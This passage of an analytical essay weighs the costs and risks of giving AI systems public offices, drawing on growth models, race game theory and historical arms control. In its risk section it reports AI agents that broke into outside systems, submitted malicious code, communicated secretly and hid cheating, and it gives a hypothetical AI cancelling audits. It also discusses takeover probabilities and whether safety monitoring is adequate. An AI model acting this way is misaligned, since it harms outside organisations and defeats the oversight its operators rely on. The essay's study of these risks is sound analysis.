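| 1 | 63 times today's | No limit |
| 2 | 83 times today's | No limit |

The row for σ = 0.5 gives the same answer as the planning application because the two formulas are identical there. Reserved tasks put a ceiling on output only if σ is below 1, which Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti assume in their growth model. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer.

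The table overstates how much output must be lost by reserving tasks for humans, because it is based on the same number of people doing them. If AI did everything else, many workers could move into the reserved jobs. With ten times as many people in those jobs and σ at 0.5, output would rise to about 53 times today's level instead of 9. This might work for planning officials and teachers, but not for a prime minister, because a country can have only one.

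Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much growth to expect. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), one forecast in Jones and Tonetti's draft paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), is that AI will make output only about 4% higher by 2040. The draft's numbers are still preliminary. In its fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects at least 30% a year by then, because they think AI will take over human tasks earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. An economy doubles in less than six years at 13% growth, and in less than three at 30%.

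Withholding power from AI may cost little for decades if Jones and Tonetti are right, since AI couldn't do many of the reserved tasks well anyway. If their critics are right, the law reserving those tasks for humans could become one of the last weak links, and keeping it would cost far more. People who expect AI to transform the economy soon should therefore expect withholding to cost the most, although many of them are also the most worried about the danger from AI.

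Jones adds that weak links may make the danger arrive sooner while delaying the benefits. An economy needs nearly every link to work before it grows much faster, but someone who wants to do harm has to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could do little for growth, but a criminal could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Japan's reactors

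Caution has led to deaths before. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. People used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that there were about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the large cities studied, and concludes that higher prices killed more people than the accident itself.

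The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident. That comparison is difficult because most of the accident's victims died from the stress of the evacuation, and those deaths are hard to count. The estimate leaves out deaths from the air pollution that the extra fossil fuel caused, but also any accident that the shutdown may have prevented.

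Japan's reactor shutdown shows that caution can cause deaths that nobody thinks to count, since a death in a cold flat doesn't look like the result of energy policy. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Japan gave up electricity it already had, while a country that withholds positions of power from AI can still use it as an adviser. Japan could also restart its reactors, so the worst consequences of its decision ended.

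### When withholding is worth the price

Suppose that putting an AI in office would add a probability p of serious abuse or error, which would cause a loss L. If withholding the office means giving up a benefit B, then withholding is worth it when

p × L > B.

Here p has to be the extra risk that comes from the office, because an AI adviser can do harm too.

In the earlier health service example, keeping the minister in charge led to 500 additional deaths a year, so B is 5,000 lives over ten years. Withholding becomes worthwhile when the probability of the worst case reaches B/L, which depends heavily on L, the loss in that case.

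| What happens if the AI goes wrong | Deaths | Withhold if the chance over ten years is above |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament soon dismisses it | 20,000 | 25% |
| Nobody can remove it for years | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| It kills everyone in a country of 60 million | 60,000,000 | about 0.008% |

So saving the same 5,000 lives could justify a one-in-five risk if parliament can dismiss the AI, but not a one-in-ten-thousand risk if the AI might kill everyone. The calculation leaves out what a country might lose to rivals that do give AI power. It also assumes that self-government has no value in itself, so anyone who accepts Amodei's argument about legitimacy would withhold power at lower risks than these.

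### How little anyone knows about the risk

Nobody has a good estimate of p. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from its models' misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to the Japanese site ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026). Risks of 1% and 0.01% could both be called low, but in the example above only the 1% risk would be a good reason to deny office to an AI that nobody could remove.

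Three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

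This offers little reassurance to anyone thinking of giving an AI high office. A model that is safe because its abilities are limited may also be unable to run a health service, and a model that could run one would no longer have those limits to keep it safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR got much wider access for its November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that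 the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Real incidents don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case only when staff were collecting material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

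Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower largely because the wider search included many transcripts of sessions in which Claude had no internet access. Neither rate is an estimate of how often an AI with real authority would abuse it. The count excludes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

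Experts can also agree on what happened in an incident and still draw opposite conclusions. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated secretly, broke into outside databases and hid their cheating. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take full control. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own will and is sceptical of all such probabilities, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

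Even a reliable estimate of the probability of takeover wouldn't give us p. Christiano's estimate is about building AI very fast, and much of that danger would remain if no AI ever held office. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, let alone for a ten-year appointment.

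Even when p is uncertain, one side can have the stronger case, because the higher estimates largely determine the average. If two equally credible experts put p at 0.01% and 5%, the average is about 2.5%, which is five times the break-even point for an AI that nobody could remove for years. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told 80,000 Hours that most people would agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner isn't worth even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation.

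A sceptic can fairly object that, by this method, whoever names the most frightening number always wins. Breakthrough Journal is right to ask for the actual path to catastrophe, and for a public office we can give one. For example, an AI that runs a health service could cancel the audits that would expose its mistakes, while an AI adviser would have to persuade a minister to cancel them. A government could ask how likely each such step is, and what would stop it, before arguing about the total risk.

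### When a mistake can't be undone

The break-even rule compares granting power with never granting it, but a government can also wait. Suppose an AI has a 0.6% chance of being secretly harmful, in which case it would kill a million people and save nobody. Otherwise, it would save 500 lives a year for fifty years, or 25,000 in all. The government has four options.

| Choice | Expected lives saved |
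|---|---|
| Never appoint the AI | 0 |
| Appoint it now, permanently | 18,850 |
| Test it for ten years, then appoint it permanently if it is sound | 19,880 |
| Appoint it now and keep the ability to remove it, which limits the loss to 20,000 deaths | 24,730 |

Waiting is better than making a permanent appointment now. Although 5,000 lives are lost during the wait, it avoids an expected loss of 6,000. The break-even rule would still favour the permanent appointment, because it looks much better than none. Waiting is also better in Bostrom's timing model once the model includes safety tests, because a permanent appointment now would prevent people from acting on what they learn later.

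Waiting is worth this much only if the tests work. If they caught only half of harmful systems, the expected saving from waiting would fall to 16,880, and an immediate appointment would look better. METR's doubts about detection matter most here. The removable appointment comes out best by a wide margin, but only if people could in practice remove the AI. As the wholesaler's board shows, an organisation can easily lose that ability even while it keeps the right to remove the AI.

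Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Governments could reasonably make the same distinction between offices. A mistaken hospital budget wastes money and may cause some deaths, but the next year's budget can correct the mistake. An AI that misused command of an army, however, could prevent anyone from taking that command back.

### Who pays

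The people who decide whether to withhold power from AI have a motive to withhold too much, because they rarely suffer the main harm from doing so. If a judge releases a defendant who then kills someone, the judge may end up in the newspapers. If the judge jails a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, that person may lose a job and a home, and nobody will know the judge was wrong. Ministers and doctors who keep their authority also keep their salaries, while patients wait longer for treatment.

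AI companies, by contrast, have a motive to put AI in positions of power. Cotra notes that scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophic loss of control just as much as the companies' staff, but would gain much less from moving fast. The same is true of nearly everyone else. A company that persuades a government to put its AI in office would earn the fees, while the whole population, including people too young to vote, would bear the risk.

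If a society decides to keep humans in charge for everyone's sake, it has a good reason to share the burden. It could use general taxation to pay for enough judges, doctors and officials to keep waiting times short. Otherwise, people who happen to be ill or awaiting trial would bear most of the burden through longer waits.

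## How one actor's restraint changes what rivals do

A society that keeps human judges, ministers and generals may face rivals that let AI decide. Some people conclude that restraint does more harm than good because it causes a race in which each actor takes more risks for fear that a less careful rival will get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises this view and describes the view's first rule as never slowing one's own AI development, whether through regulation or voluntary restraint.

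"Restraint causes races" can mean that the restrained actor falls behind, that its rivals speed up, or that the eventual winner is less careful than the winner would have been without the restraint. Each of these can be true without the others, though people tend to assert them together.

### A contest between two actors

In a simple contest model, two actors compete for a prize worth 100 to each, a number chosen only for illustration. Actor 1 spends effort x and actor 2 spends effort y. Actor 1's effort counts θ times as much as actor 2's, so actor 1 wins with probability θx/(θx + y). Restraint lowers θ because an actor that waits for people to decide gets less out of the same effort.

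Each actor spends more until one extra unit of effort adds exactly one unit of expected winnings:

100θy/(θx + y)² = 1 for actor 1, and 100θx/(θx + y)² = 1 for actor 2.

So x = y, and putting this back into either equation gives x = y = 100θ/(1 + θ)².

| θ | Each actor spends | Actor 1's chance of winning | Actor 1's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
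| 0.5 | 22.2 | 33% | 11.1 |

If a leader's restraint lowers θ from 2 to 1, the contest becomes closer, and both sides raise their effort from 22.2 to 25. If the two sides start out equal, restraint that lowers θ from 1 to 0.5 makes the contest more lopsided. Both sides then reduce their effort to 22.2, but the restrained actor's chance of winning falls to one third. Restraint weakens the actor's position in both cases, but its rival raises its effort only in the first.

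Restraint can make the winner less careful on average if it slows the leader a lot but keeps few extra decisions for humans. Suppose the leader keeps 20% of important decisions for humans and its rival keeps 10%, so that the winner keeps 16.7% on average. If the leader raises its share to 50% and θ falls to 1, the average rises to 30%, even though the leader has lost its advantage and both sides are trying harder. But if the same loss of speed raised the leader's share only to 22%, the average would fall to 16%.

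The contest model's predictions about effort are somewhat doubtful. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), the model's formula makes this type of contest discourage effort, whatever numbers one puts into it. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) discusses stronger contestants who don't choose the effort the formula predicts, perhaps because they fail to anticipate that weaker ones will ease off.

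### Trading caution for speed

The contest also assumes that the rival's caution stays the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops that assumption. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

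In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the team's enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than watching a rival win. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

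s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are less careful when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They are more careful when μ is high, because capability then matters more and cutting corners gains them little.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins, but its lead Δ limits how careful it can be. If it chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The second team gains by doing so if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), its payoff from losing, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its AI causes a disaster 70% of the time.

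Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. When μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

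Surprisingly, information can raise the danger. Teams that don't know where they stand all choose the same level of caution, but a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. More information can also lower the danger. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, two teams have a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and a 67% chance when each also knows its rival's.

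### What happens if one team refuses to cut corners

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team plays its best response, so they don't examine a team that commits itself to caution, but we can work out what would happen from their rules. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, where the leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.3. If the leader publicly commits to 0.5, its rival can win with slightly less than 0.2. The leader then loses, and the winner is less careful than the leader would normally have been, as critics of restraint fear.

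If the leader commits to 0.8 instead, its rival can win with slightly less than 0.5 and has no reason to go lower. The leader still loses, but the winner is more careful than the leader would have been in an ordinary race. Moderate restraint therefore does the most harm in this model, because the leader gives up its lead while the rival is still under pressure to take risks.

A team could also leave the race. When μ is 2 and everyone knows everything, the chance of disaster falls from 53% to 42% if one of three bitter rivals leaves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that resources shift from safety to speed when the industry's total is split among more firms. With enough firms, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching its goal to leave it worse off. Fewer competitors should therefore help, but the benefit could vanish if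 the firm that leaves is the most careful one.

### Caution as the share of decisions kept for humans

We can apply Armstrong and colleagues' model to positions of power by reading s as the share of important decisions that an actor keeps for humans. An army with an s of 0.8 would let AI make one important decision in five. This reading fits the model's main idea, since humans take time to decide and a rival can get ahead by letting AI decide instead.

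The reading is less convincing where it relies on the model's assumption that each bit of caution slows an actor by the same amount and adds the same amount of safety. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a company that keeps a decision for humans can lose time and gain little protection. But people still beat AI at some tasks, and keeping those for humans may make an actor more effective.

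The model also assumes that the race ends, after which only the winner's caution matters. Competition between firms or armies has no such endpoint, and they can change how much they delegate to AI every year. The losers' caution matters too, because a country that lets AI run its police and then loses the race still has AI policing its citizens.

### Rivals who race because they are afraid

In the model, enmity gives every team a reason to want to win. Some states may race mainly because they fear what would happen if someone else won. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival.

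A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres while it still could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. An AI that could defeat any army could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Even if the AI stayed obedient, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own democracy.

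Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would rather have nobody race than win. They call this a trust dilemma. Their example gives a state the following payoffs, arranged here to match their description in words:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q to the state and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better if the state is more than about 11% confident (q above one ninth) that its rival will also hold back. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would be 50%. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, like the conflict between humans and AI that Salib and Goldstein describe.

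Much therefore depends on whether governments would prefer a world without superintelligence to one in which they alone had it. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that a government that accepts the usual argument for racing should prefer a world without it. But a government that thinks it could control the technology and avoid a war may put the lone racer's payoff at 12.

They also give an example in which even a government that cares only about survival would race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building one therefore looks safer. But this assumes that American restraint leaves the 20% unchanged. If restraint reassured China enough to lower the figure to 5%, holding back would be safer. If China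 saw an opportunity and the figure rose to 40%, the case for racing would be stronger.

### When only the leader holds back

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation in which restraint does invite a rival to race. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racer wins. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. In between, they may face a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe.

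The leader may also pause alone. It is likely to win even with the delay, so it has little reason to take the risk of racing. The state behind it races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. They expect it to become less common as more people come to fear losing control of AI, because states would then have more reason to pause.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It concludes that the risk of a disaster shared by everyone doesn't slow the race, however terrible the disaster would be. This makes sense if a rival would take the same gamble a month later, since waiting would then protect nobody. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful partly because a pause in their model can prevent the gamble. Fear of disaster is therefore not enough to stop a race unless states also believe that holding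 back would lower the risk.

Experiments offer a little evidence about how people respond. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but added to the risk of a setback if that player won or tied.

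Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analyses, which covered 338 people, this raised the odds by roughly 80 to 90%, other things being equal. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. This suggests that one player's restraint can encourage the other's, but a player whose rival pulls ahead may still feel forced to take risks. The evidence is tentative, because the researchers looked for these patterns after neither of their planned predictions had held up. Governments also have much more at stake than the participants did.

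### Restraint that rivals can see

A frightened rival will relax only if it can tell that the other side has held back. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous, but their result concerns information about who is ahead. Learning whether a rival has stopped can reduce the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that become more likely to cause a disaster as they advance the technology. Each would like to be ahead, but past some point each would also stop if the other did. If both can see immediately when the other stops, they stop by that point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

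Faster news of a rival's stop doesn't always help, though. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. The outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive, compared with the average time a continuing race would take to end in disaster. If the delay is more than 2.3 times that average, the firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting for proof would be too risky. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3 times the average, each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop, so neither ever does. Below 0.56 times, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a rational rival would find out and follow quickly.

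In that model, a firm that stops can't start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down and speed up freely while safety research advances steadily. In one example, a leader slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then matches its pace, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

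Which response is stable depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint can both be stable. When the danger is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so an endless race is no longer stable. Secrecy makes restraint harder at intermediate levels, because a firm can build a lead before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company.

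Inspections can also expose a state's secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying without learning anything that threatens its security. This is easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and isn't used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. They doubt that arms control would work for AI in general.

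A promise to keep humans in positions of power would be even harder to check than a ban on superintelligence. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether a general or an AI chose a target. An inspector in the command room might find out, but would also learn the war plans. And a general who approved everything the AI proposed would still pass the inspection. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification therefore gives little support to an agreement that limits only AI's authority.

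### Autonomy that harms its own user

Most of these models assume that a careless actor endangers everyone, but AI that makes decisions by itself may mainly harm whoever uses it. A bank whose AI makes bad loans loses its own money, and an army whose AI misreads the battlefield may lose its own soldiers. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which unsafe developers bear the risk themselves, as the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did.

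Restraint can be an advantage when handing decisions to AI risks ruining the prize. In the two-actor contest, suppose actor 1 hands so many decisions to AI that its effort counts 1.5 times as much as its rival's, but it has a 40% chance of ruining the prize if it wins. The prize is then worth only 60 to actor 1 but still 100 to actor 2. Solving the contest with these values gives actor 1 a 90/190, or 47%, chance of winning. Actor 1 is therefore less likely to win than its rival, even though its effort counts for more, and it has only a 28% chance of winning the prize without ruining it.

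People don't always respond to such risks, however. In the experiment, participants often chose the unsafe option even when the risk to themselves could reach 90%, about as often as when it could reach only 60%. So an actor that would gain from restraint may still copy a reckless rival.

### What would decide between the cases

A government considering whether to withhold an office from AI would first need to know how much speed it would lose. An army could measure this by running the same exercise with and without human approval. If approval takes two minutes and the enemy needs an hour to respond, θ barely changes and most of the argument about racing no longer applies. It would still apply to decisions as urgent as missile defence.

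An actor considering restraint would need to know how close its rivals are. Slowing down can intensify the contest if the actor is ahead, but if the two are level, its rival may relax. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead gives an actor room to be careful, but it loses that room if it uses up the whole lead on caution.

The rival's motives matter as much as its position. A rival that is afraid should spend less when others visibly hold back and more when they speed up, while one that wants to dominate should keep spending whatever they do. Governments could look for these patterns in budgets and deployments, although a rival has a reason to hide them. They could also estimate how long it would take to discover that a rival had secretly handed a decision to AI, and how much of a lead the rival could gain in that time.

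Finally, they would need to know who suffers when delegation goes wrong. If accidents mostly hurt the actor that delegates too much, a careful government can let a reckless rival go ahead and learn from the rival's mistakes. If one accident could kill people everywhere, the government also needs the rival to be careful, and its own restraint will do little to encourage that if the rival can't see it.

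## Whether rivals have kept restraints

Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, although both depend on the same physics. If one country's restraint always made its rivals speed up, countries would have raced to build both. Much of the difference comes from who suffers when someone is careless, whether rivals can detect cheating, and how much the winner gains.

| | Who suffers from careless use | Can rivals see cheating? | What the winner gains | What happened |
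|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly the enemy | Tests and missiles, yes | Possibly survival | A race, then partial limits |
| Nuclear power | Mostly the user and its neighbours | Yes | Electricity | No race |
| Biological weapons | The enemy, and sometimes the user | Hardly | Little, for a nuclear power | One superpower stopped and the other cheated |
| Self-driving cars | Road users, and then the company | Mostly | A large market | Some careless firms failed |

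### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would get a bomb first. By 1942, Germany had given up on building one before the war ended. American intelligence officers had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the project continued. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads.

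Restraint came later, mostly where each side could watch the other. The 1963 test ban covers explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries can detect from far away. It leaves out underground tests because the American and Soviet governments couldn't agree on inspections. They eventually accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) treats those inspections as a precedent for monitoring AI. The world now has roughly 12,000 warheads, although the last of these treaties expired in February 2026.

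By contrast, Italy closed its last nuclear reactors in 1990 after a referendum, while neighboring France got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy had to import electricity, some of it from France, but French reactors didn't make Italians less safe from attack. Other countries have also given up reactors without forcing anyone else to build more, though Japan's shutdown led to deaths at home.

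Most civilian offices resemble the power station. If France let AI sentence offenders, Germany could keep its human judges and see how the French experiment went. Command of an army is more like the bomb, because a faster enemy is a threat. Over time, though, civilian offices could also affect military strength. If AI-run companies and ministries let one country grow by 13% a year while its neighbour grew by 2%, its economy would nearly triple relative to the neighbour's in ten years, and it could buy a much larger army.

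### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme in secret, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

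The Soviet cheating is the best historical evidence for people who distrust restraint. But the United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons, and the people who died at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens. The case also doesn't show that American restraint caused the cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If many of his colleagues thought the same, they weren't taking advantage of American restraint, because they didn't know about it.

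A secret transfer of authority to AI would be at least as hard to detect as a secret biological weapons program, because it needs no fermenters or bacteria. The temptation could also be greater, because a hidden weapon doesn't deter anyone, while an army that secretly lets AI make decisions could benefit from its speed every day.

### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that a race needn't reward carelessness. Developers needed more than two decades to get the cars onto ordinary roads, because safety limited how much they could expand each trial. The firms that took more risks did worse. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving business two years later. In 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly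 because officials said the company had misrepresented the car's safety. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis the following year, while the more cautious Waymo kept growing.

This evidence comes from only a few companies, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. Tesla sold driver-assistance software to ordinary motorists while still improving it, and stayed in business after several fatal crashes. Still, the case shows that regulators can make caution an advantage for companies when harm is visible and regulators can revoke permits.

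An AI that runs a warehouse or a taxi fleet is in much the same position, but the mistakes of an AI that runs a whole company or a ministry may take years to appear. Also, no foreign regulator could suspend an army's permit.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The race argument is strongest for weapons. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that chooses its own target doesn't need the link. Some people therefore argue that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their rivals build them. Suppose 30 drones will reach a ship within a minute and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only 12 shots in that time, so the other 18 drones will get through unless the ship's defences can fire without approval.

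The argument applies only to decisions that must be made in seconds. A ship under attack can't wait for a person to decide, but an army choosing which buildings to bomb usually can. The school in Minab could not move, and American forces would have lost little military advantage against that target by taking longer to check it. A democracy could let AI shoot down missiles and drones and still have people choose every target on land. It would also have a domestic reason to keep human soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order.

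Such a rule would be difficult to verify, because a software update could allow a drone that had needed a pilot's approval to choose its own targets. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. But the talks work by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement. Even a joint declaration of principles on military AI was supported by only about a third of the countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026, and the United States and China opted out, as Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

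### Control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed on one narrow limit, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, a news report on a campaign for international limits on AI, mentions this as one of the few limits that already exist.

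Neither country gave up much by agreeing. Each has submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so it gains little from a computer that could launch missiles a few minutes sooner, and it could lose everything if the computer made a mistake. The agreement includes no inspections, but neither country has much reason to break it.

It also leaves much real authority open to AI, which could still interpret the warnings on which a president acts. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He had no authority to launch anything. If an AI did his job and made a mistake, a human leader could still make the final decision but have only the AI's report to go on.

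### How long a leader could hold back

American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, but estimates of their lead vary. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available models that can't be downloaded. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. President Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. People disagree partly because companies don't release all their best models.

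If a leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its rival's speed, its lead lasts L/(1 − f) months.

| Lead | Leader stops | Leader goes at half speed | Leader goes at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

So even with a short lead, a leader that wants time for safety research can slow down moderately for a year or more, but it can't stop for long. It could have more time than this, because rivals learn from its products and published research and so might slow down too.

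China also has less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A developer with 7% of a leader's computing power could train an equally good model once training had become about 14 times as efficient. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a 14-fold improvement takes between eight months and two and a half years. Most estimates of the actual gap are shorter than two and a half years, so an advantage in computing power alone can't guarantee a long lead, though it would make it harder for China to pull ahead.

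These numbers apply to slowing down AI development. Keeping human judges doesn't slow a country's AI laboratories at all, so a country could do it for decades without losing any of its lead. Withholding authority from AI puts a country at a disadvantage in a race mainly where AI in that position would let it move faster, as in an army or in a laboratory where AI designs the next AI.

### Plans to slow the leading companies

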